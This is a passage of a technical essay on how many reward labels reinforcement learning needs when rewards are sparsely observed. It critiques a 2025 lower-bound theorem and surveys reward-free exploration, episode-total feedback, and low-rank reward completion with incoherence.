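| 1 | 6,666 | 1.78 million |
| 0.1 | 66,657 | 17.8 million |
| 0.01 | 666,567 | 178 million |

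Every row needs the same number of labels, about 6,666 if they are exact and 1.78 million if they are noisy. This number grows with N because no cell's label carries information about another cell. Each label takes 1/p visits on average, which is where the factor 1/p comes from. A supervisor who watches the robot ten times as often shortens the training tenfold but does the same amount of scoring. If scoring takes ten seconds per label, the exact labels for this table take about 18.5 hours, whatever p is.

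If a visit to cell i reveals its reward with probability pᵢ, getting one label from that cell takes 1/pᵢ visits on average. When these probabilities differ between cells, the factor 1/ρ in Kazemipour and colleagues' bound applies the largest of these averages to every cell, because ρ is the smallest pᵢ.

Esposito, van der Hoeven and colleagues (2022), in *Learning on the Edge*, proved a result for bandits that contains both factors. In their model, an adversary chooses the losses in advance, and playing arm i reveals the loss of arm j with a fixed probability p(i,j) that the learner does not know. When each of K arms reveals only its own loss, with probability p, the best possible regret over T rounds is of order √(KT/p), up to logarithmic factors. The regret per round, √(K/(pT)), falls below D only once T exceeds K/(pD²). So the order N/(pD²) was known for problems with one state by 2022,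 along with an algorithm that matches it.

A learner needs samples for every cell of the table even when every reward is visible (p = 1), so missing rewards are not the main reason the number of samples grows with the table. Steier reports that for finite MDPs in this setting, the rate of SAH³/ε² episodes is both a lower and an upper bound, up to logarithmic factors.

Having to learn the transitions could in principle account for part of that sample requirement, but the spike argument shows that an unknown reward is enough to cause it, since the learner in that argument has no transitions to learn. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, make the same point about their own lower bounds. They distinguish three kinds of access to an MDP, in which the agent can act and see what follows, jump to any state, or jump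 to any state and also know the transition rule completely. They prove their bounds for the third and most generous kind, where only the reward is unknown, and conclude that the difficulty does not lie in exploration as people usually understand it.

### Theorem 1 of the 2025 paper

Shihab and colleagues begin their theory with a lower bound for general rewards, which they call a "fundamental impossibility". They consider episodic finite MDPs in which the agent sees each reward with probability p ≤ 1/(10SA), whatever its policy. They claim that for any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T, there is a family of reward functions for which distinguishing functions that differ by ε in expected return takes on the order of SA/(pε²) samples.

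The proof uses the spike family, in which each table has a spike of height ε/(1 − γ) in one cell and zeros elsewhere. Its first claim, that the optimal values of any two of these tables differ by exactly ε, is false in general. In a bandit, where the learner can play any arm at any time, the best policy always plays the arm with the spike and earns the same whichever arm that is, so the difference is zero. The difference is also zero in any MDP where the two cells are equally easy to reach and to return to.

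The claim is false in every MDP whose table has three or more cells, even if access is unequal, because three different numbers can't all be exactly ε apart. If b is ε above a and c is ε above b, then c is 2ε above a.

The spike's height, ε/(1 − γ), is also wrong for its purpose. A policy's return from the spike is this height multiplied by the expected number of discounted visits to the cell, so the return is ε only if that number is 1 − γ, or 0.1 when γ = 0.9. An agent that can stay in the cell from the start makes 1/(1 − γ) = 10 discounted visits, for a return of 100ε.

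The proof then moves from pairs of functions to the whole family. Shihab and colleagues correctly say that the learner needs at least one informative label to distinguish two of the functions. But if only two candidates are left, it can get that label by visiting one of the two cells, which takes about 1/p steps regardless of the table's size. The factor SA appears only when the learner must find the right table among all N, so the theorem, which is worded in terms of distinguishing functions, is false for a pair.

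The paper justifies the step to N functions with the coupon collector's problem. A collector who receives coupons at random from N equally common kinds needs about N ln N of them to complete the set. For N = 10,000, this is about 98,000 when the next term of the formula is included. The problem does not describe a learner that chooses its cells, because such a learner does not receive them at random and can stop well before it has seen them all. The stated conclusion, order SA/p, has no logarithm and matches the result of direct counting. The paper calls this a number of observations, but with visible rewards this rare it must be a number of visits, of which only about SA produce observations.

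The proof so far gives a bound of order SA/p, but the theorem states SA/(pε²). Shihab and colleagues account for the difference in one sentence, which says that "standard techniques" for converting the result to regret yield the stated bound. Those techniques can't supply the missing factor of 1/ε² in this construction. That factor reflects how many noisy labels it takes to detect a small difference, but the rewards here are deterministic, so one label from the spike cell identifies the table with certainty, however small ε is. The sweep described above finds the spike in order SA/p steps for every ε > 0, which contradicts a lower bound of order SA/(pε²) once ε is small.

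The proof never uses two of the theorem's conditions, that regret grows more slowly than T and that p is at most 1/(10SA). The second condition is severe. For a table of 10,000 cells, p must be at most 0.00001, so one visit to every cell would reveal at most a tenth of a label on average. The worked example's p = 0.01 is 1,000 times too large. Almost every practical case also violates the condition, including the 10% of labelled episodes that Amodei and colleagues suggested for first experiments. The spike bounds, by contrast, hold for every p above zero.

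### A repaired version

The proof needs reward tables with different optimal policies. Suppose the agent picks one of S states at the start, stays there, and chooses among A actions at every step. Each of the N tables puts a spike of height D on a different state-action pair. A policy that settles on that pair earns D at every step, for a return of D/(1 − γ), and a policy that settles on any other pair earns nothing. All N tables therefore have the same optimal value, but no two share an optimal policy.

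Set D = ε(1 − γ), so that the wrong choice costs exactly ε. A policy that loses less than ε/2 must then spend more than half of its discounted time in the spike cell, and anyone who reads the policy can name that cell. A learner that finds such a policy with probability 2/3 has therefore solved the spike problem, and both bounds apply to it. With exact labels it needs order SA/p steps. With noise of variance 1 it needs order

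SA/(p(1 − γ)²ε²)

steps, which is at least as large as the rate in the theorem.

The agent can choose among 1,000 rooms even if it has only ten actions at the start. Three successive choices lead it through a tree of 111 junctions to any room, and the short delay multiplies every return by γ³. The argument does require that the agent can commit to one room. The robot can't choose its state in this way, because objects turn up on its desks at random. Its policy fixes an action for every state, so even a blind guess includes the spike cell with probability 1/A.

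So the printed proof still supports the order SA/p, and the order SA/(pε²) becomes correct once the labels are noisy. In the one-state case, the rate itself follows from the bound of Esposito and colleagues and, at p = 1, from much older work on bandits. The rate is therefore hard to accept as one of "the first impossibility results for general sparse-reward RL", which is how Shihab and colleagues describe their theorem.

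### Linear or exponential

The theorem also does not support the word "exponential", because its bound is polynomial in S, A and 1/p. At the largest p the theorem allows, 1/p = 10SA, so the order SA/p becomes 10(SA)², which is quadratic in SA. In the literature, an exponential lower bound usually means one exponential in the horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. According to Du and colleagues, the earlier proofs of this kind embedded a bandit problem with exponentially many arms in an unstructured MDP with exponentially many states.

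In a binary tree, for example, the agent makes H choices between left and right and ends at one of 2ᴴ leaves, only one of which gives a reward. This is the spike problem with N = 2ᴴ, and each episode reveals one leaf. With p = 1, succeeding with probability 2/3 takes about 699,000 episodes for H = 20 and about 733 billion for H = 40. The number of episodes grows exponentially in H but still linearly in the number of leaves. In Theorem 1, there is no quantity like H that makes S grow exponentially.

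Shihab and colleagues compare their lower bound with a rate of order k(d + log SA)/ε², for a reward matrix of rank k and learned features of dimension d. Their formal statement of this rate counts reward observations, or labels, whereas the lower bound counts visits. To count visits, the rate for structured rewards needs an extra factor of 1/p, since an agent that exploits low rank waits just as long for each label. Under their condition on p, this factor is at least 10SA, which is more than the whole saving from structure in their formula. Measured in labels, the comparison is between SA/ε² and k(d + log SA)/ε². This saving could still be large, but Theorem 1 can't establish it, because the lower bound applies even to tables with a single non-zero cell, which have rank one, the lowest non-trivial rank.

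## How the bound changes with the goal and the form of feedback

The order N/p applies when the learner must find one good cell and each label describes one cell. Other tasks change the goal or the feedback. An agent may need a good policy only for its own office, or it may have to be ready for any office. A supervisor may give one score for a whole morning's work instead of scoring single actions. According to Steier, a sample-complexity bound depends on what the learner must deliver, the source of the data, and the structure of the problem.

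### Recovering the table or finding a policy

The most literal goal is to recover every reward, which in a table without structure takes a label from every cell.

Finding a near-optimal policy can take far fewer labels. Let v(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy visits a cell. The policy's return is the sum of v(s,a)R(s,a) over all cells, and two policies with visits v₁ and v₂ differ in return by

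Σ (v₁(s,a) − v₂(s,a)) R(s,a).

A label therefore helps to choose between two policies only if one visits its cell more often than the other. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta et al., 2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot has four moves in a small walled grid that holds an apple, some corn, a cherry and a pear. Only two routes could be best. Both pick up the cherry and neither picks up the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

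Some of this saving comes from prior knowledge about the reward. The example assumes that more food is always better, which rules out routes that collect less. Without a limit like this, any cell the agent can reach might hold a reward large enough to change the best policy. Knowing the range of the rewards is often enough. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, all rewards after the first 30 steps together add at most 0.9³⁰ × 10, or about 0.42, to the return. An agent that needs a return within 0.5 of the best can therefore leave every cell 30 or more steps away unlabelled.

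In the spike family, by contrast, any of the N cells could be the one that matters, so finding a good policy takes nearly as many labels as recovering the whole reward table. Aiming only for a good policy reduces the number of labels needed only when the transitions, or some knowledge of the rewards, make some cells irrelevant.

Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, IDRL, keeps a probability distribution over reward functions, samples several of them, and computes the best policy for each. It then picks the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain and makes the query that should reduce this uncertainty most.

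In their experiments a program answered the queries from a known reward function. One pair of tasks had a simulated robot move along a corridor and stop at a goal, with ratings of short clips of its behaviour as feedback. After 20 queries, a swimming robot trained with IDRL had a regret of 2.4, against 11.8 to 13.3 for random queries and for two methods that consider only the reward. For a four-legged robot the figures were 2.2 and 15 to 17.5. The reward model behind the better policies was not necessarily more accurate overall, which is direct evidence that recovering rewards and finding a policy are different goals. (Twenty ratings could be enough because the reward was linear in a set of features. They would not go far in an unstructured table.)

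IDRL's advantage was smaller elsewhere. In a driving simulator it did only slightly better than choosing queries by how much they reveal about the reward. On eight standard locomotion tasks, with 1,400 clip comparisons, it did better on average but worse than random queries on a few. It is also slow. The swimming task took it about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler methods. Lindner and colleagues also concede that a reward model learned this way for one environment may generalise poorly to others.

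### From reward error to lost return

How accurate does a learned reward table have to be? Let R̂ be the learned table, π\* the best policy under the true table R, and π̂ the best policy under R̂. Write J for true return and Ĵ for the return that R̂ predicts. Adding and subtracting the predicted returns gives

J(π\*) − J(π̂) = [J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)] + [Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest predicted return. With v\* and v̂ for the visits of the two policies, it follows that

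regret ≤ Σ v\*(s,a) [R(s,a) − R̂(s,a)] + Σ v̂(s,a) [R̂(s,a) − R(s,a)].

The regret is at most the under-estimation along the best policy plus the over-estimation along the learned one. If no entry is wrong by more than η, the regret is at most 2η/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, every entry must be right to within 0.005.

A table that is exact in every cell the best policy visits can still produce a bad policy. Suppose that setting paper aside scores 0.5 and throwing it away scores −1, and that the desk robot's only error is to predict 0.8 for throwing paper away. The robot will throw away every sheet and lose 1.5 points each time. If a quarter of the objects are paper, the loss is 0.375 points per step, or 3.75 in discounted return. Labels from a supervisor who demonstrates good behaviour and scores only that would never reveal the error.

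The inequality also explains why pessimism and optimism can work. If R̂ never exceeds the true reward, there is no over-estimation, so only the best policy's cells need accurate values. If R̂ is never below the true reward, the remaining errors are in cells that the learned policy will visit, so an agent that sees its rewards will correct them.

Training usually controls a reward model's average error over a dataset, which is a weaker condition than accuracy in every cell. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a low average error guarantees low regret if every cell has a positive share of the data and the error is small enough. The inequality above yields a version of this result. If the average error is e and the rarest cell makes up a share D of the data, no entry can be wrong by more than e/D, so the regret is at most 2e/((1 −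 γ)D). For data spread evenly over 10,000 cells, with γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, e must be below 0.0000005. This limit shrinks as the table grows, because D can be no larger than one divided by the number of cells.

The negative result applies to any fixed error e above zero, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the cells that a high-regret policy visits together make up less than a share e of the data. A reward model that predicts 1 in those cells and is exact everywhere else then has an average error below e, yet the high-regret policy is optimal under it. If the environment contains more than 1/e high-regret policies, no two of which share a cell, then under any data distribution the cells of at least one of them make up less than a share e of the data, so no data distribution is safe at that error.

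Fluri and colleagues found similar problems when training also penalises the policy for departing from a reference policy, as reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly does. These results concern the worst reward model that fits the data, so they show that a low test error can't guarantee a good policy. They don't predict how often training will produce a reward model that fails this way.

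### Being ready for any reward

An agent may also have to explore before its reward function is chosen. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) splits this task into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent moves through the MDP and records states and actions, but sees no rewards. In the planning phase, it receives a complete reward function, possibly chosen adversarially, and must compute a near-optimal policy from its records without acting further. The same records must suffice for every reward function.

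To explore, their algorithm invents a reward for each state and each step of the episode, equal to 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. For each reward, it runs an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm to find policies that reach that state at that step. These rewards resemble the spike family, except that the agent knows where each spike is. The algorithm then collects data with a random mixture of the policies it found and estimates the transition probabilities.

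Some states are too hard to reach for this to work, and the algorithm can ignore them. Jin and colleagues call a state insignificant at a given step if every policy reaches it at that step with probability less than δ = ε/(2SH²). There are at most SH combinations of state and step, and an agent can earn at most H from any of them onward, so the insignificant ones together add at most SH × δ × H = ε/2 to a policy's value.

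For small ε, about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and any algorithm needs at least order H²S²A/ε². If the reward function is fixed in advance, the number of episodes grows as SA, so preparing for every reward function adds a factor of S. Suppose an action leads from a lobby to one of 1,000 rooms, each with nearly the same probability. The agent can judge the action under one reward function by estimating its average reward, a single number, but to judge it under every reward function, it must learn the probability of each room.

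The exploration phase uses no labels, so these bounds count only the samples needed to learn the transitions. Jin and colleagues remark that their results also cover rewards the agent observes while exploring, because learning the reward is "typically not the statistical barrier". An agent that has visited every significant cell often enough to learn the transitions has also seen each of those cells' rewards often enough to learn them.

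That holds when each visit shows the reward. If rewards are observed with probability p and the labels are noisy, the lower bound for learning rewards is of order SA/(pε²), leaving aside factors of H. This exceeds the S²A/ε² requirement for transitions when p is below 1/S, or one visit in a thousand for 1,000 states. Shihab and colleagues' theorem assumes p ≤ 1/(10SA), which is well below that threshold, so labels are the limiting factor there even for an agent that must be able to optimise any reward function. For an agent with a single reward function, the requirement for transitions is only of order SA/ε², so labels become the limiting factor once p is well below 1.

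Jin and colleagues' lower bound applies only to agents that must be able to optimise every reward function. Their paper left open whether order SA is enough when the reward is fixed but stays hidden until exploration ends.

Structure in the transitions can remove the extra factor of S. *Spectral Entry-wise Matrix Estimation for Low-Rank Reinforcement Learning* (Stojanovic, Jedra and Proutiere, 2023) reduces the order from S²A/ε² to SA/ε² when the transition matrices have low rank. For problems that are linear in d features, *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) gives a bound of order d³H⁶/ε² episodes, which does not depend on S or A. When only the optimal value function is linear, the number of samples needed becomes exponential. Low-rank transitions reduce the number of steps needed, but they don't reduce the number of reward labels if the reward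 table has no structure.

### When good cells are common

If a share q of the cells is good, a learner that picks cells at random and waits for a label at each finds a good one after about 1/q labels, or

1/(qp) steps,

whatever N is. With q = 0.01 and p = 0.05 this is about 2,000 steps, for a table of ten thousand cells or ten billion. The spike is the case q = 1/N, for which the formula gives N/p again. The learner needn't know in advance what counts as good, provided that labels are exact. The best of 299 randomly chosen cells is in the top 1% with probability 95%.

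The bound is independent of the table's size only if finding one good cell is enough. The desk robot needs a good action for every kind of object. If a fraction q of the actions is good in each state, the robot needs about 1/q labels per state and S/(qp) steps in total, assuming it can return to each state as often as it likes. When good actions are common, the factor A disappears but the factor S remains, so with a million states the robot still needs more than a million labels.

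When rewards depend on whole sequences, good policies can be rare even if good actions are common. In the binary tree of the previous section with H = 20, one of the two actions is right at each step, but a random policy succeeds in only about one in a million episodes. The relevant q is then the share of good policies. A pretrained language model may start with a large enough q to be useful if a fair share of its initial answers is already acceptable.

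### One score for a whole episode

The total reward of an episode can be much more informative than a label for one cell. Suppose a table of 10,000 cells has a single noiseless spike, and the agent can visit any half of the cells in one episode. The total shows which half contains the spike. The agent then splits the remaining 5,000 cells in the same way, and it finds the spike after 14 totals because 2¹⁴ is more than 10,000.

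The agent now needs 14 labels instead of thousands, but not many fewer steps. Its episodes visit 5,000 cells, then 2,500, then 1,250, and so on, for a total of about 10,000 steps. If the supervisor scores an episode only with probability p, the agent must repeat each one 1/p times on average, so the number of steps is again of order N/p.

Few agents can visit any half of the cells they choose. An episode of H steps covers at most H cells, so visiting all N takes at least N/H episodes. In the binary tree, an episode's total reward gives information about only one leaf.

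Noise can eliminate the reduction in labels. If each reward has an independent error with variance 1, the total over 5,000 cells has a standard deviation of about 71, so detecting a spike of height 1 takes several thousand repetitions. Over all the halvings, the agent needs on the order of 10,000 labels, as many as if it had labelled single cells, and each early label now takes thousands of steps. The agent still needs fewer labels if the error arises once per episode, for example in the supervisor's judgement of the total, and does not grow with the episode's length.

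The choice of goal matters even more when feedback gives episode totals than when it labels single cells. Suppose each episode has two steps, and the states at the first step are different from those at the second. Raising every first-step reward by 1 and lowering every second-step reward by 1 leaves all totals unchanged. A learner therefore can't recover the reward table from any number of totals, but the best policy is the same for both tables.

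*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) shows how to learn a policy in a finite MDP from only the total reward of each episode. The agent knows which state-action cells it visited, so each episode gives one linear equation for the rewards. If two visits to cell a and one to cell b score 5, and one visit to each scores 3, then a is worth 2 and b is worth 1. With noise, the agent fits all SA rewards by least squares. It also has to choose policies whose visits make the equations informative. This is a linear bandit problem, because a policy's expected return is the inner product of its vector of expected visits and the unknown vector of rewards.

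Their guarantees compare with the best possible rate for ordinary feedback as follows, up to logarithmic factors and for SA ≥ H.

| Feedback | Transitions | Method | Regret over K episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | Known | Optimism, computationally hard | SAH√K |
| Total only | Known | Posterior sampling | (SA)^(3/2) H√K |
| Total only | Unknown | Posterior sampling with an exploration bonus | S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K |
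| Every reward | Unknown | Best possible | H√(SAK) |

The optimistic method is guaranteed to bring the average regret per episode below ε after order (SA)²H²/ε² episodes, compared with SAH²/ε² for an agent that sees every reward. With 10,000 state-action pairs, the first bound is 10,000 times larger, though still polynomial. Some of that gap may come from the proof, since Efroni and colleagues left open whether the special structure of visit vectors allows a better rate than linear bandits do in general.

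For large state spaces, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, replace the size of the table with a quantity called coverability. It is the smallest number C for which some fixed distribution over cells gives every cell at least 1/C of the probability that any policy can give it at a given step. If many policies lead to the same few cells, C is small. In a bandit with N arms, some policy always plays any given arm, so C = N. Their algorithm needs about

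CdH³/ε²

episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where d is roughly the number of parameters in the functions that the agent uses to model rewards and values. S and A do not appear separately. For a table with no structure, though, both C and d can be as large as N, and the bound grows as N², as Efroni and colleagues' does.

The guarantee requires the chosen classes of functions to contain good approximations to the true rewards and the optimal values, and a further class to be rich enough to represent one step of planning from any candidate. The bound is then within about a factor of H of the one for an algorithm that observes every reward. Comparisons between pairs of episodes give a similar bound if the probability of preferring one episode to the other follows a standard logistic model.

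The algorithm fits rewards and values together. Chen and colleagues show that the more obvious procedure, fitting a reward model to the totals first and then exploring optimistically with it, can trap the agent in a region where its episodes yield no useful information. In the worst case, no number of episodes is enough.

Learning from total rewards can provably take exponentially more episodes than learning from individual rewards. This happens in a problem with two steps, known transitions, and rewards that depend on d unknown weights. An agent that sees both rewards finds a policy within ε of the best in about d²/ε² episodes, but one that sees only their sum needs a number exponential in d, even to come within 0.1 of the best.

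The proof reduces the problem to a bandit already known to be hard, and a small example illustrates the idea. Suppose the agent chooses a direction in d-dimensional space, and let x be the cosine of the angle between it and a hidden direction. Before scaling, the first reward is 1 − x and the second is x + max(0, x − ½). The first reward alone reveals x, so without noise, d well-chosen trials locate the hidden direction. But the sum of the two rewards is 1 + max(0, x − ½), which equals 1 unless the chosen direction is within 60 degrees of the hidden one. In 100 dimensions, fewer than one direction in a million is that close. The agent therefore faces a spike problem again, with q shrinking exponentially in d.

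This is consistent with the upper bound, because a policy can pick any of these directions, which makes C enormous. But a guarantee proved for labels on single cells may fail for totals, even when the reward has only a few unknown weights. Rewards that are linear in known features avoid this particular failure, because their total is linear in the same d weights, applied to the features summed over the episode.

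## What low rank buys, and why it is not enough alone

Shihab and colleagues hope to get below the order-N bound by assuming that the reward table has low rank. A table has rank one if every entry is the product of one number for the state and one for the action, R(s,a) = u(s)v(a). It has rank r if it is a sum of r such products and of no fewer:

R(s,a) = u₁(s)v₁(a) + u₂(s)v₂(a) + … + uᵣ(s)vᵣ(a).

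The u's are the row factors and the v's are the column factors. The desk robot's table has rank one if, for example, each object has a value to its owner, −1 for a wrapper and 1 for a phone, and the supervisor scores throwing the object away at minus that value, setting it aside at that value, and leaving it at zero. The row factor then lists the objects' values, and the column factor is (−1, 1, 0).

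Film ratings are the usual motivation for assuming low rank. In *The Power of Convex Relaxation*, Candès and Tao (2009) argue that a table of users' film ratings should have roughly low rank because only a few factors contribute to a person's taste.

### Counting the free numbers

The r row factors contain rS numbers and the r column factors contain rA. Not all of these are free. In a rank-one table, doubling every u(s) and halving every v(a) changes nothing, and in general one can multiply the row factors by any invertible r × r matrix and undo it in the column factors. That removes r² numbers and leaves

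r(S + A − r),

the count that *Matrix Completion With Noise* (2009) gives for rectangular tables. If an agent has fewer labels than this, infinitely many tables of rank r can fit them. Krishnamurthy and Singh (2013), in *Low-Rank Matrix and Tensor Completion via Adaptive Sampling*, point out that this limit, up to a constant, also binds a learner that chooses its cells.

| States | Actions | Rank | Cells | Free numbers |
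|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,000,000 | 9,975 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 10,000 | 5,025 |
| 1,048,576 | 3 | 1 | 3,145,728 | 1,048,578 |

The first table shrinks a hundredfold and the second by only about half. When there are fewer actions than states, low rank saves at most a factor of A/r, so a problem with few actions has little to gain. The last row shows the desk robot with 20 yes-or-no variables. Even at rank one, with only one label needed per free number, the labelling still takes 121 days, down from 364.

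The number of labels needed still grows with S because every state has its own entry in the row factors. Suppose there are two actions, and in each state one of them scores 1 and the other −1. This table has rank one, with u(s) equal to 1 or −1 and column factor (1, −1). One label shows which action is better in that state, but the agent can only guess in states without a label. To act well in every state, it needs S labels, which is half the entries in the table.

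Low rank alone therefore can't make the number of labels independent of S, or even logarithmic in S. Shihab and colleagues' rate of k(d + log SA)/ε² labels grows slowly with S, so it must rely on something besides low rank. That is probably their learned features, which can connect a state without labels to states that have them.

### Completing a small table

Suppose a rank-one table has a row for each of two states and a column for each of two actions. The agent has seen 2 and 4 in the first row and 3 in the first column of the second row. The rows of a rank-one table are multiples of each other, so the second row must be 1.5 times the first, and the missing entry is 6.

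The same rule applies to the desk robot. The supervisor has given 1 for throwing a wrapper away and 1 for setting a phone aside. If the supervisor also gives −1 for setting a wrapper aside, the score for throwing a phone away must be 1 × 1/(−1) = −1.

The rule fails if the first entry is 0 instead of 2. If its neighbors are still 4 and 3, no rank-one table fits. If the 4 is also changed to 0, every value of the missing entry fits, because a row of zeros is a multiple of any other row. When the first entry is close to zero, small labeling errors can change the prediction a lot. If the true value is 0.02 but the label is 0.01, the prediction doubles.

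The rule extends to any rank. Choose r states and r actions, called anchors, such that the r × r block W where they cross is invertible, and label those r rows and r columns in full. Let c be the row of labels for state s under the anchor actions, and b the column of labels for action a in the anchor states. Then

R(s,a) = c W⁻¹ b

for every other cell. The labels number rS + rA − r², which is exactly the count of free numbers, so with exact labels and good anchors a learner can meet the lower limit.

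Shah, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Low-Rank Matrix Estimation*, built a reinforcement-learning algorithm around completing such tables. They assume that the optimal value table, rather than the reward table, has low rank. Each entry in the value table is a reward plus the discounted return that follows it. For finite problems, they reduce the order of samples from SA/ε² to max(S,A)/ε² if the discount factor is small enough. But Stojanovic, Jedra and Proutiere (2024) object in *Model-free Low-Rank Reinforcement Learning via Leveraged Entry-wise Matrix Estimation* that the analysis takes the anchors as known, when a learner that has not seen the table doesn't know them.

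### Every spike has rank one

Every table in the spike family has a reward of D in one cell and zeros elsewhere. It has rank one because it is the outer product of two vectors. The first is D at the spike's state and 0 at all others, and the second is 1 at the spike's action and 0 at all others.

The rank-one tables therefore include the whole spike family, so the lower bounds for unstructured rewards hold unchanged for rank-one rewards. A rank-one table with 1,000 states and 1,000 actions has 1,999 free parameters, but finding a good cell with probability 2/3 takes about 667,000 exact labels in the worst case.

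Counting free numbers is misleading here because it assumes that each label determines one of them. A zero far from the spike determines almost nothing, since it implies only that u(s) or v(a) is zero, and both usually are. For a spike, the only usable anchor block W is the spike's own cell, so finding the anchors is the same task as finding the spike. *Restricted strong convexity and weighted matrix completion* (2010) makes the general point that parameter counts reflect low rank but not how far a table's weight is concentrated in a few entries.

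*Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (Candès and Recht, 2008) opens its discussion of which matrices one can recover with a table that has a 1 in the top-right corner and zeros elsewhere. If a learner sees a random 90% of the entries, there is a 10% chance that it sees only zeros and can't tell the table from a blank one. *Harnessing Structures in Big Data via Guaranteed Low-Rank Matrix Estimation* (2018) says that one can't recover a low-rank matrix that is also sparse. This is a concern for anyone who wants to use matrix completion for games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare.

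### Incoherence

The condition that excludes the spikes is incoherence. To define it, write the table in a standard form, the singular value decomposition:

R = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

Here the row factors u₁, …, uᵣ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and so do the column factors. The positive numbers σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ are the singular values. The leverage score of state s is

(S/r) × (u₁(s)² + … + uᵣ(s)²),

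and the score of an action is the same expression with A and the v's. Over all states these scores average 1. The coherence μ is the largest score of any state or action, and a table is incoherent if μ is small. For a square n × n table μ lies between 1 and n/r.

The completed two-by-two table, with rows (2, 4) and (3, 6), has a row factor proportional to (2, 3) and a column factor proportional to (1, 2). The larger state score is 2 × 9/13, or about 1.38, and the larger action score is 2 × 4/5 = 1.6. The coherence is the larger of the two, 1.6, out of a possible maximum of 2.

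A spike in a 1,000 × 1,000 table has coherence 1,000, the maximum for rank one, because its row factor u is 1 in a single state and that state's score is 1,000 × 1. A rank-one table of the same size whose entries are all 1 or −1 has coherence 1, because every u(s)² is 1/1,000.

The definition does not include the singular values, so the condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose every reward in the 1,000 × 1,000 table is 1, except for one cell where it is 1.01. This table has rank two, and the span of its row factors contains the vector that is 1 in the exceptional state and 0 elsewhere. The coherence is therefore 1,000/2 = 500, again the maximum. The assumption excludes any table that is constant except for one cell, however small the difference. Some of the excluded tables matter in practice, such as one in which a single action is disastrous in a single state and all the other rewards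 are orderly.

Candès and Tao argue that "most" low-rank matrices are incoherent, in the sense that randomly drawn factors have small coherence with high probability. But reward functions aren't drawn at random, and a designer who rewards only the finished task produces one closer to a spike.

### Recovery by the nuclear norm

Given some labels, the natural approach is to look for the lowest-rank table that fits them, but this is computationally intractable in general. Candès and Recht report that all known exact algorithms take time doubly exponential in n. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, and they instead minimise the nuclear norm, which is the sum of those values. The nuclear norm is convex, so standard methods can minimise it efficiently.

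The two minimisations don't always agree, and the two-by-two table is small enough to check. For a table of that size, the square of the nuclear norm is the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant. With x for the missing entry, it is

29 + x² + 2|2x − 12|.

The rank-one answer, x = 6, gives 65, but the minimum is 49, at x = 2, so the method fills in 2 and gets the table wrong. If the learner has instead seen the 6, the 4 and the 3, and the 2 is missing, the expression becomes 61 + x² + 2|6x − 12|, which is smallest at the correct value, x = 2. In this example the nuclear norm recovers a small missing entry and underestimates a large one. The method works when the hidden cells account for little of the table's weight, which is likely under incoherence and random labels.

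In their simplest form the recovery theorems concern an n × n table of rank r and coherence μ, in which each cell independently has an exact label with the same probability. If the expected number of labels is at least

C μ r n log² n

for a certain constant C, then with high probability the true table is the unique minimiser of the nuclear norm, and the method recovers every entry exactly. This form appears in Chen, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2013), in *Completing Any Low-rank Matrix, Provably*. The first theorem, by Candès and Recht, needed on the order of μrn^(6/5) log n labels when the rank is small. Candès and Tao brought the growth down to n times a power of log n, under a stronger version of incoherence, and Recht (2009), in *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion*, shortened the proof and reduced the power to two.

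The proof rests on a certificate. Suppose there is a table Y that is zero in every unlabelled cell, has no singular value above 1, and whose inner product with R (the sum of products of matching entries) equals the nuclear norm of R. Let X be any other table that fits the labels. X and R differ only in cells where Y is zero, so Y has the same inner product with both. Because Y has no singular value above 1, its inner product with X is at most the nuclear norm of X. The nuclear norm of X is therefore at least that of R. (Uniqueness takes slightly more.)

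The table u₁v₁ᵀ + … + uᵣvᵣᵀ meets every requirement for Y except being zero in the unlabelled cells. To construct Y, we can keep only the table's labelled entries, scale them up to compensate for the missing ones, and correct the small errors that remain. The correction succeeds if the table's weight is spread out, because a random sample of entries then represents it well, whereas a sample would probably miss weight concentrated in a few cells.

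These theorems describe how the number of labels grows, but they are poor guides to the number itself. Recht's version has an explicit constant, which Krishnamurthy and Singh quote. At rank 5 and the lowest possible coherence, it requires more than 18 million labels for a 1,000 × 1,000 table, which has only a million cells. At that rank, it requires more labels than there are cells until the table has more than about 40,000 rows and columns. Far fewer labels can be enough in practice. In experiments by Chen and colleagues on 500 × 500 tables of rank 5, about 31,000 well-placed labels were enough, which is an eighth of the cells and about six times the number of free parameters.

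### How the requirement grows with coherence

Candès and Tao also proved a lower bound. If all we know about a table is its rank and an upper limit μ on its coherence, and the labels fall at random, then any method needs on the order of

μ r n log n

labels. Apart from one factor of log n, nuclear-norm minimisation is as good as any method can be.

The logarithm comes from the need for at least one label in every row. Without a label for some state, an agent can't know that state's entry in the row factors. If labels fall at random, reaching all n rows is the coupon collector's problem again, and takes about n ln n labels. For 1,000 rows, that is about 7,500 random labels, compared with 1,000 if the learner could choose which rows to label.

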